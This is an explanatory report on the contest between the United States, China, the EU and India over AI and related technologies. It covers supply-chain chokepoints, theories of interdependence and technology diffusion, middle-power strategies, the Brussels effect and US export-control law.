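# The contest for AI and other frontier technologies between the United States, China, the European Union and India

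## The four powers and the AI supply chain

The United States, China, the European Union (EU) and India compete for control of artificial intelligence (AI) and several other new technologies that their governments see as sources of economic and military strength. Much of the competition is over what AI developers have to buy: processors, the machines that make them, electricity, and a few obscure metals. Governments restrict sales of these goods to rivals, subsidise production at home, and offer access in exchange for concessions. The sharpest dispute is between the United States and China, whose trade truce of October 2025 is due to expire in January 2027. A summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 ended without an extension. Chris Miller expected AI supply chains to become the main area of conflict in *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 2026).

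### Why AI needs so much computing power

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus a procedure for combining them with whatever the user types. In training, the developer repeatedly feeds text or images through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Running the finished model on a user's request is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and the computing power that performs them is usually called "compute".

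As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two for every token processed. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a single chip running at its peak would need some 95 years. Ten thousand of them, working at a third of their peak, would need about ten days. Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A single inference request takes little compute, but if a billion people each used a thousand tokens a day from this model, a month of use would consume as much compute as the training did. A shortage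 of chips therefore limits a country's ability both to build models and to serve them.

Better engineering can lower these figures. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US congressional committee, describes how Chinese developers rely on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token. Demand has grown anyway. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that compute has doubled about every six months since 2010.

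### From minerals to applications

The AI supply chain runs from minerals, chipmaking tools and chips through data centres and cloud services to models and applications. Gambacorta and Shreeti's *The AI Supply Chain* divides it into five layers, which suits the paper's focus on competition between technology companies. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (University of Cambridge, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to single inputs such as helium. The more detailed division is better for identifying chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that a state with authority over them can deny the product to others.

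**Minerals.** China dominates the start of the AI supply chain, more through refining than mining. It refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). For the rare earths used in permanent magnets, China's share rises from about 60% of mining to above 90% of refining and almost 95% of finished magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026). Its share of primary gallium production is even higher, at 99%, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. The main processor in an AI system uses silicon, but gallium compounds go into other circuits for high-performance computers, telecommunications and weapons.

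The US imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. Refiners get most gallium as a by-product of aluminium ore, and producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016. With production concentrated in China, Chinese export controls have left European gallium prices at around five times the Chinese domestic price, according to IEA data from 2026.

**Chipmaking tools.** Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The Dutch company ASML had 94% of the lithography market in 2025, according to a JPMorgan estimate reported in KSL's *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which chipmakers need for the smallest circuits. EUV machines cost about $200 million each, and ASML has sold nearly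 all it can make through 2027. Nikon and Canon of Japan and a few Chinese firms sell systems that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology.

ASML depends on Carl Zeiss in Germany for its optics and on Cymer, its American subsidiary, for its light sources. El Financiero's *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión* presents the Cambridge map researchers' conclusion that three countries hold the lithography chokepoint jointly and that none can exploit it alone. That seems right, provided it allows for one government pressing another. Washington has pressed the Dutch government since 2019 to restrict what ASML sells to China. Lithography is also only part of the chipmaking equipment market, which TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values at $136.2 billion. ASML took about a fifth of that, and the next four suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research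 and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

**Chip design.** Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designs over 80% of the GPUs used for AI, according to the OECD. It owns no factories. Its position rests partly on CUDA, the software layer developers use to program its chips, because switching to another supplier can mean rewriting code. AMD, also American, is its closest rival in GPUs, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres with help from outside firms such as Broadcom and Marvell, according to the research group Epoch AI. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and Britain's Arm together have more than 60% of the market for chip design software.

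China also has chip designers, chiefly Huawei and Cambricon. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of that, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Chan. The OECD quotes a higher estimate for Huawei, 28% of the market. On either estimate, Nvidia's share in China has fallen from the 90% or more it held before 2023.

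**Fabrication, memory and packaging.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* tracks the parts of an AI chip: logic wafers that do the calculating, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Its managers said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. The company has an interest in that number, which is probably too high now, since Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026 and Cambricon plans 500,000, largely from Chinese factories. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the other advanced manufacturers.

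China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines. It makes small circuits with older equipment by printing each layer in several passes, which lowers the share of usable chips and raises the cost of each one. Chan regards this manufacturing constraint, rather than chip design, as China's main near-term bottleneck.

The think tank MacroPolo lists only three producers of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging is more dispersed, among ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China, though TSMC increasingly packages its own advanced chips. But advanced AI chips also require an insulating film, and one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes more than 95% of it, according to Infobae's *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026). Europe is nearly absent from this stage. It makes about 7% of the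 world's chips and very few of the most advanced ones, and Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026) reports that Europe accounted for none of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2026.

**Data centres and electricity.** Operators install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, where electricity is the largest running cost. The IEA expects US data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 level and about 9% of the country's demand. American developers complain of slow grid connections. China has less trouble supplying power, having added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Extra power cannot replace chips, but it lets Chinese operators use less efficient ones.

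**Cloud services.** Most AI developers rent their compute, and the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 60% of the world cloud market. *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts their share in Europe at more than 65% and that of the largest European provider at about 2%. The main Chinese providers, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, are expanding in emerging markets. Suppliers and customers at this stage own pieces of one another, so the word "chain" is slightly misleading. In Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti* (2026), the researcher David G. Widder points out that Nvidia invests in companies that then buy Nvidia chips. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in the model developer Anthropic, which trains on Amazon's cloud, and ASML owns a stake in the French developer Mistral.

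**Models.** Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai lead in China. In April 2026, Chan estimated that their models were several months or more behind the American ones.

Most leading American models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the developer's servers and pay for the answers. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, adapt and run on their own machines. (Open weights are less than full open source, since the training data usually stays private.) The difference matters to governments because a company or a state can cut off a closed service but can't recall model files that have already been downloaded, though users still need chips to run them.

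Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer avoid some of the cost of training from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that Washington has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and that Beijing calls the charge unfounded. Chan takes the accusations seriously but doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

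**Applications** are the last link in the chain. They are the products people use, such as chatbots, coding tools, hospital software and robots. Companies can build them on models from other countries. Airbnb, an American company, runs much of its customer service on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A country's place in this chain depends on whether one looks at its companies or its territory, and Liu and Turobov record both. Swiss companies supply nine of the 137 elements, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland, while Vietnamese companies supply one element and Vietnam hosts four. Neither kind of link proves government control. By number of elements, the United States ranks first and Japan second, just ahead of China. That ranking is a reason for caution about such counts, which give an element with twenty suppliers the same weight as EUV lithography.

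### The four powers

By population and output the four fall into no single order.

| | Population | GDP in 2025, market exchange rates | An indicator of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 340 million | about $31 trillion | $650 billion planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (Chan) |
| China | about 1.4 billion | about $19.5 trillion | over $53 billion across three years by Alibaba alone (Chan) |
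| European Union | about 450 million | about $21 trillion | plan for around €200 billion, public and private |
| India | over 1.4 billion | about $4 trillion | about $1.2 billion over five years for the government's IndiaAI Mission |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because they mix one year's corporate spending, one company's plan, a political target and a state budget. A closer comparison is between single companies. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The American lead in funding is large however the figures are compared. The European figure comes from the EU's AI Continent Action Plan. Shrivastava (2026), in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*, doubts that the plan will end dependence on American cloud companies.

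The United States and China each have frontier laboratories and a government that can act on security grounds on its own authority. In Chan's account, American companies are racing to build ever more general systems, while Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and public services. China is also trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home.

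The EU has a market as rich as China's and can make laws for all of it. But its treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Dutch government, not the European Commission, decides on export licences for ASML's machines. Europe therefore has to put together a common position each time such a question arises. When members of the US Congress proposed in April 2026 to force allies to match US export rules, the Dutch trade minister responded first, and Germany, France and others then backed the minister.

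India is the world's most populous country but has no frontier laboratory. It helped found the Non-Aligned Movement during the Cold War, and its governments still avoid binding alliances. It has nonetheless joined Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* lists engineering talent and growing mineral processing as India's contributions. Shrivastava describes a domestic policy that starts from applications, such as voice systems and models for Indian languages, and accepts foreign technology further up the supply chain. This is a modest version of sovereign AI, a state's effort to own or legally control the chips, data centres or models it depends on. The Cambridge researchers consider the complete version, in which one state controls the whole supply chain, impossible.

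### The other technologies on the list

Governments usually group AI with other technologies. In October 2023 the European Commission listed ten critical technology areas and chose four to assess for risk first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. A White House list of February 2024 also includes robotics and advanced materials. China's planners back quantum technology, biomanufacturing and "embodied" AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and India has had a National Quantum Mission since 2023.

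The Commission said it grouped these technologies because they could transform many industries, they have military as well as civilian uses, and governments could use them to violate human rights. They also share suppliers. Rare-earth magnets go into humanoid robots, weapons and equipment for AI data centres, so a restriction on magnets affects all three. Experts cited by The Straits Times say China controls roughly 80% of several layers of the hardware for humanoid robots. A country can therefore trail in AI models and still have a strong position in the robots that will run them.

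### Kinds of evidence

People who argue about this contest use very different kinds of evidence. Theories explain how a large market or a chokepoint could give a state power, without showing that it has. Statutes and plans record what governments permit or intend, but they are a poor guide to capacity: Liu and Turobov found that 117 policy documents left a third of the 137 elements unmentioned. Country studies can compare a plan with the factories that followed, though only one country at a time. Chip counts rely on estimates of what companies keep secret, and model rankings depend on which tests were chosen, so both are less exact than they look. Comparisons of China before and after the chip controls can detect a change, but not show what would have happened without the controls. Cases in which a supplier cut off a buyer come closest to a direct test of power, but there are few of them.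 Company disclosures give hard figures for sales and losses, though executives write them with investors and regulators in mind. Votes, agreements and memberships show which governments line up together, but governments may give up little by signing.

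## Theories of how technology and market size give states power

A state could draw power from technology by controlling a company that others can't avoid, putting a new technology to use faster than its rivals, or hosting the developers of the best AI models. It could also have so many wealthy customers that foreign companies accept its rules. These ideas lead to different policies. A government that wants chokepoints will pay for gallium refineries or chipmaking tools, whereas one that cares about adoption will train engineers.

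### Control of hubs

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The term comes from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article on how states use economic networks to coerce others. The article describes networks as nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, connected by ties that carry money, goods or information. Most large networks have a few hubs, which are nodes with far more ties than the rest.

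Hubs form for ordinary commercial reasons. New members of a network tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Many services become more useful as more people use them, and a company with many customers learns more from them than a small rival can. Once a hub exists, a customer who would prefer a different one gains little by switching unless others switch too.

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from the bank that later became Citibank. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had wanted cheaper and safer messages, but governments could also use the system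 against one another.

Governments have used SWIFT both to gather information and to deny others access to it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist financing. SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. Farrell and Newman call such surveillance the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. They call denying access to a network the "chokepoint effect". In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, prohibited SWIFT from serving targeted Iranian banks. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a priority in the negotiations over the country's nuclear programme.

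To do this, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. Many of the internet's hubs are in the United States, and American agencies collected enormous amounts of data from them. But Washington had few legal means to make internet companies cut off a whole country, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests anyway. The EU also had authority over SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, but it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and used its authority only when all its members agreed.

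If several states share authority over a hub, they may have to act together, as with the lithography chokepoint, which the Netherlands, Germany and the United States hold jointly. But one government may be enough if it can seriously harm the company that runs the hub. When the United States threatened new sanctions in 2018, SWIFT cut off important Iranian institutions even though the EU opposed the move.

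Farrell and Newman distinguish the power that comes from authority over a hub from the power of a large market. A country with many consumers can shut out a foreign seller, but the seller can look for customers elsewhere. A state with authority over a hub can interfere with trade between two other countries, as the United States tries to do when it presses the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China.

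Only some bottlenecks in the AI supply chain are hubs in the strict sense. Nvidia's CUDA software is one, since developers write for it partly because other developers do. Cloud services come close, and a government with authority over a cloud company could in principle cut off its customers and also demand their data. Gallium is different, because a buyer who wants another source can pay for a refinery without persuading anyone else to switch. EUV lithography is somewhere in between. It has almost no network effect, but its know-how is so hard to reproduce that money alone won't quickly replace ASML. These differences hardly matter to a government planning a cut-off next month, but they matter a lot over ten years.

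Farrell and Newman also acknowledge limits to their theory. The oil market has too many sellers to have a single point of control, and a country that trades little with the rest of the world has less to lose from being cut off.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose earlier work on interdependence Farrell and Newman criticise, expected such imbalances to fade. They argued that dependence usually runs in both directions, that the world has more than one hub, and that others fill the gaps over time. Farrell and Newman reject this for the short and medium term but accept part of it for the long term. They argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the disadvantages. A threat to cut off a state's access makes staying less attractive, even if nobody carries it out, because the state has to allow for losing that access.

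Targets therefore start to build substitutes. After the United States excluded ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its supply chains in 2018, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Russia looked into alternative payment systems after Western governments threatened to cut it off from SWIFT. Farrell and Newman think that losing allies would damage American power more than losing adversaries, because European states already control some hubs and could build others. Germany's foreign minister discussed separate European payment channels in 2018.

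The theory therefore implies that a state's power to deny others access weakens with use, but it does not predict how quickly. Farrell and Newman call their two case histories a "plausibility probe", and both centre on the United States. The histories are good evidence that domestic institutions matter, but much weaker evidence about how long a determined target needs to escape its dependence, which decides whether chip controls make sense.

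### Wide adoption or a frontier lead

The ability to hurt a rival doesn't make a country more productive. For that, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), looks to general-purpose technologies. These are technologies such as electricity or computers that keep improving, have uses in many industries and combine well with other inventions. (The usual abbreviation is GPT, which has nothing to do with the name ChatGPT.)

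Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if it invented little of it, gains more than one that dominates a few new, fast-growing industries. Theorists of "leading sectors" argue instead that a country overtakes its rivals by dominating such industries and earning near-monopoly profits from them. Spreading a technology takes decades. After it is invented, schools and employers learn to train large numbers of ordinary engineers in it, and these engineers adapt it to one industry after another. Productivity rises across the economy only after that. Ding calls the training system "skill infrastructure". It included night lectures at mechanics' institutes in industrial Britain and university computer science degrees in the computer age.

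The book compares the two theories using historical cases in which they predict different winners. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing. American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles. Japan dominated consumer electronics and other new sectors in the 1980s, so the leading-sector theory predicts that it should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its economy and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s. A statistical chapter uses a larger group of countries to test the link between software engineering skills and the spread of computers.

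Ding judges the United States better placed than China in AI. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it trails in software engineering training and in how readily companies adopt digital tools. This assessment is compatible with Chan's account, in which Chinese policymakers care more than American companies do about putting AI to work, because Ding is asking whether Chinese firms and schools can deliver what those policymakers want.

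*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects critics' objections to Ding's theory, with his reply. Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts that the theory is useful to governments. He argues that a general-purpose technology is easy to identify in hindsight but hard to identify in time to act, and that few politicians will wait for the gains if they take a generation to arrive. Ding replies that researchers can estimate in advance how general a technology is, for example by counting how many different classes of patents mention it. He also thinks that governments can at least use the theory to identify policies to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

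David Kang, another reviewer, argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. Ding answers that power depends on both total output and output per person. In the early 1990s Japan reached about 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per person, while China's GDP is now around 65% of America's, so Japan was a real challenger. But with about half the American population, Japan would have needed roughly twice the American output per person to match the total. Kang is right to that extent, and the Japanese case is weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears.

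Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding treats adoption mostly as a domestic matter, when a country may adopt a technology such as AI through foreign platforms and supply chains that it doesn't control. They also ask whether AI is a special case, a question Ding's reply doesn't address. Earlier general-purpose technologies took time to adopt because people had to learn how to use them. AI might avoid that delay if it replaces workers quickly and helps to reproduce itself.

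An affirmative answer is the starting point for the opposing view, that a lead at the frontier is decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes the case in some detail. It divides competition between the United States and China into four fronts:

- "intelligence", meaning who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption
- global distribution of chips, cloud services and models
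- resilience, meaning political stability during the economic changes AI causes

Anthropic considers the intelligence of AI models the most important factor, because better models attract more users at home and abroad. It also argues that a country that starts with more compute should pull further ahead. More compute produces better models and lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. As AI models take over more of this research, the best models help to build their successors.

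In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China in AI by several months or more, and thought the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would require the US government to tighten export controls, stop Chinese developers from distilling American models and speed up adoption. The United States could use a lead of that length to strengthen its cyber defences, attract allies and help set the rules for AI.

 

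According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, a government that expects advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage will try to build the technology first and guard it closely, even from third countries.

Much of the disagreement with Ding is about how long a lead lasts compared with the time a country needs to make use of a new model. If adoption takes 15 years, a country that gets the same model 18 months later has lost only a tenth of that period, and better training could easily make up for it. If adoption takes a few weeks, the leader has the new capability to itself for nearly the whole 18 months. Ding's history supports the longer estimate, but Anthropic expects armed forces to field new capabilities "in weeks, not years".

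Each estimate is probably right for some uses. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But software security suits fast adoption, because programmers can test a fix immediately and don't have to wait for factories to be rebuilt. Hospitals and ministries will take longer to adopt AI. A frontier lead therefore seems most valuable in cyber operations and some military tasks, and least useful for predicting which economy will be larger in 2040.

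The claim that a lead compounds is less certain. Anthropic itself says Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier despite having far less compute. It attributes this to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. It wants governments to stop all three, and would gain commercially if they did because Chinese developers are its competitors. Even if this explanation is correct, a lead lasts only as long as governments and companies can block these routes.

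Anthropic also concedes much of the diffusion view. In its unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones, but China adopts AI faster and sells cheap, adequate AI services across much of the world. Anthropic accepts that these advantages could outweigh having weaker models. Both sides therefore think adoption matters, but they disagree about how much a government should give up to protect a lead.

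### Choices for middle powers

Middle powers have economic weight but don't lead in frontier AI and can't win the race to build it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) apply the logic of diffusion to these states and argue that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. The research group Forethought is optimistic for an economic reason. It argues that most of the other things AI needs to be useful are outside the United States, so much of the gain should arise there too.

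This works only if middle powers can get the models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Each variable can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds: Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

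In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the leading companies are far ahead of the rest. Nobody else can copy their systems, because these need huge amounts of compute and the companies have learned to block distillation. The American lead over China grows, and Washington has the means and a motive to keep the best models from foreigners. The researchers advise some middle powers to hold a position in the supply chain that the United States needs, or to create some other dependence that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

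The two variables also suggest what would matter most in the other worlds. If progress is fast but cheap models keep up, as the name Transform or Die seems to describe, every country can get good models, so access is no longer the main problem. Countries with slow institutions fall behind, much as Leicht and Ball would expect. If progress is slow and the gap is small, presumably Adopt for Advantage, the world is closest to Ding's history. Governments would have time to train people and would gain little from building an expensive national model.

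Tiered Access probably combines slow progress with a large gap. Middle powers would still depend on the owners of the best models, but they would have more time to negotiate terms. Forethought suggests that they host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. Middle powers could also side with a superpower. Chatham House considers this the most rational course for some states, especially those with serious security threats or little technical capacity, because it gives them advanced technology quickly. However, these states would have less freedom to act independently. They may have to accept the superpower's standards, and they suffer if relations worsen or priorities change.

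No government knows which future it will face, so the Carnegie researchers look for strategies that do well in several. They conclude that leverage at a chokepoint is useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information and keep options open, but not to wait for certainty. They cite Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be worse off today if it had not.

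That advice is hard for most middle powers to follow because they have nothing comparable to the Netherlands' ASML. A middle power that used its chokepoint against the United States would also give American companies a reason to find another supplier, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts. Such leverage probably works better as a quiet deterrent than as an open threat.

Forethought suggests adoption as an alternative source of leverage, because AI companies lose more money by cutting off a country that buys a lot from them. But heavy use also makes a cut-off more harmful to the country. The company would still have customers elsewhere, while a health service that has reorganised itself around a single foreign model may have no replacement. Adoption therefore protects a country only if it could switch to another model without too much expense or disruption.

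The matrix is a little too tidy. Its variables are linked, as the Carnegie researchers acknowledge, because heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and widen the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the task. A cheap model may be fine for answering customers' questions but useless for defending a power grid against the newest attacks, so one country could be in two of the four worlds at once. The gap is also partly a political choice. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories, the source of many open-weight models, seem to be keeping more of their best models private. If that continues, the frontier premium will rise for countries such as India without any change in the technology.

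### The Brussels effect

The EU can gain influence when its rules spread beyond its borders, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect in her theory. This influence does not require a chokepoint or a frontier laboratory. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies choose to sell EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other legislatures adopt similar laws.

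Five factors determine whether a de facto effect occurs:

- **Market size.** A large market gives companies a reason to comply instead of leaving. The same companies must also sell elsewhere, or they have no way to carry the rule abroad.
- **Stringency.** EU rules have to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects. Otherwise compliance changes nothing abroad.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Skilled regulators write rules that companies can follow and authorities can enforce. Good rules may also make compliance a mark of quality for customers in other countries.
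- **Inelasticity.** Demand has to hold up when compliance makes a product more expensive or less capable. If European customers stop buying, the market shrinks, and if foreign customers do, companies have a reason to sell them a different version.
- **Cost of differentiation.** Keeping a separate EU version has to be expensive. This is most likely when a rule affects an early decision in development, so that the company would have to maintain two sets of technology side by side.

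An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. A firm earns 20 in the EU before paying compliance costs of 5. Making a separate EU version would cost another 4. Applying the EU rule to its products everywhere would avoid that 4 but lose the firm 2 in other markets, where some customers prefer the old product. The table compares the firm's choices, counting leaving the EU as zero.

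| EU earnings | Loss from applying the rule worldwide | Result of complying worldwide | Result of a separate EU version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 − 5 − 2 = 13 | 20 − 5 − 4 = 11 | Comply worldwide |
| 20 | 10 | 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 | 20 − 5 − 4 = 11 | Make an EU version |
| 8 | 10 | 8 − 5 − 10 = −7 | 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 | Leave the EU |

More generally, let R be the firm's EU earnings, C the cost of compliance, D the cost of differentiation and L the loss from applying the rule worldwide. The firm stays in the EU if R is greater than C plus the smaller of D and L. If it stays, it complies worldwide when L is less than D. Market size therefore helps determine whether the firm stays, but once it stays, only D and L determine whether it applies the rule worldwide.

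So a small market can sometimes export a rule. With EU earnings of 8 and a worldwide loss of 2, the firm in the example would still comply everywhere and come out ahead by 1. A large market lets a regulator impose more expensive rules before firms leave, but it doesn't make firms apply those rules elsewhere.

China's market is large, but foreign companies often already make separate products for it, so they have little reason to follow Chinese rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expect Chinese rules to spread mainly through the products that Chinese firms export. India's position is weaker than its population suggests, because it depends on how much companies earn there. The Indian economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so many companies would lose less by leaving India than by leaving the EU.

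For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a partial effect. The proposed act placed its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide compliance was particularly likely for medical devices, some legal software and some systems for managing workers. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where products tend to be more regional. They also expected some developers of general-purpose models to meet certain EU requirements by default, so that their customers could build compliant products.

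The theory is weaker for AI because companies can often change software for one region at little cost. A developer that serves its model from its own data centres can switch off a feature only for European users. Rules about labels or particular features may therefore stay in Europe, while rules about how a developer trains or documents a model are more likely to spread.

A shortage of compute weakens the EU's influence in another way. In the calculation above, a firm that leaves the EU loses its earnings there, but a developer short of chips could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. If those customers brought in 15, staying in the EU would be worth only 5 more than leaving. That is less than the 7 that worldwide compliance costs in the first row of the table, so the firm would leave even though the EU market looked very profitable. The theory also largely leaves out other governments,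 which may press the EU to soften its rules instead of letting their companies adapt.

EU-style laws can spread to other countries even when EU-compliant products don't. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes for this de jure effect. Foreign legislators may copy an EU law because they think it is good. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies or make similar rules a condition of trade. Companies that already comply worldwide also have less reason to oppose an EU-style law at home, so the de facto effect can encourage the de jure one. They thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the AI Act because it had borrowed from many EU laws before, but they did not expect it to copy protections for individuals against the state's own use of AI.

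## What United States export law restricts

For AI chips, the United States has both the authority and the institution that Farrell and Newman consider necessary to exploit a hub. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations. Since October 2022 it has used these rules to limit China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has reversed itself several times.

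Most of these rules require the seller to apply for a licence rather than banning the sale outright. BIS decides each application under a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost every application, while "case-by-case" review leaves it free to decide either way. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy rather than the list of controlled goods, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026.

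### How the law reaches companies and factories abroad

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this group includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. The chip rules generally treat all D:5 countries and Macau the same way, so most requirements for Chinese companies also apply to companies from other D:5 countries, such as Russia.

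The Entity List names companies, institutes and people that exporters may not supply without a licence. In one round of 36 additions, BIS required a licence for every item under its jurisdiction and adopted a presumption of denial, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*. A listed company such as Huawei therefore has trouble buying even ordinary American parts that unlisted companies can buy freely.

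A listed company can get around these restrictions through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but Washington agreed to suspend this security rule in trade negotiations with China. After the October truce, BIS announced a *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which now runs until January 10, 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*.

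The foreign direct product rule matters more for AI, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan and a law limited to goods leaving the United States would not cover them. The rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the factory that makes them is such a product. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools. If the chip is powerful enough, the factory needs a licence from BIS to deliver it, even though nothing enters the United States.

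BIS has several versions of this rule and added more in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and a chip remains under US jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

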